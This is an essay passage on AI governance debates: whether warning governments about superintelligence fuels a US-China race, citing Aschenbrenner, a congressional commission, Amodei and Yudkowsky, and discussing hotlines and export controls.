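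Alexander had been doubtful about slowing AI down. In 2015 he feared careless developers but did not suggest regulating them, and in 2022 Grace was answering his arguments against slowing down. By 2026 he was defending inspections of every large data centre. He had not become fonder of regulators in general, and still complained about how the government regulates medicines and watches bank accounts.

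### Whether alarm speeds up the race

Shulman's generation stayed cautious because they worried that alarming governments about superintelligence would speed up the race to build it. The magazine *Palladium* has revived that worry. A general who hears the warning may believe that superintelligence would bring power but assume that his own engineers can handle the danger.

Some events since 2023 support this. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence was near and dangerous, and concluded that the United States must build it before China did. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Both took the technology as seriously as Yudkowsky did but wanted nearly the opposite policy.

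The objection would have been stronger in 2000, when silence might have kept officials uninterested for some years. By 2026 the companies were telling investors, customers and presidents how powerful their systems would become. If the people who worry about extinction stopped talking, governments would still hear about the systems' power but less about the danger. Silence would also make it very hard to agree on a treaty, since no government will give up an advantage without an explanation.

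Governments can also respond to alarm by cooperating. Amodei reported that the White House had agreed with China on a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline does not restrict anyone, but officials can use it to find out whether a strange event is an attack or an accident.

How campaigners describe the danger probably matters too. Yudkowsky wrote that if the United States acted first, China needed to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. Aschenbrenner presented the development of the same technology as a contest that one side would win, which gives the other side reason to hurry. Amodei's plan falls between these, since he wants to coordinate with China on safety but keep denying it advanced chips. The export controls may give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely, but Chinese officials could easily take them as evidence that the United States is still trying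 to win.
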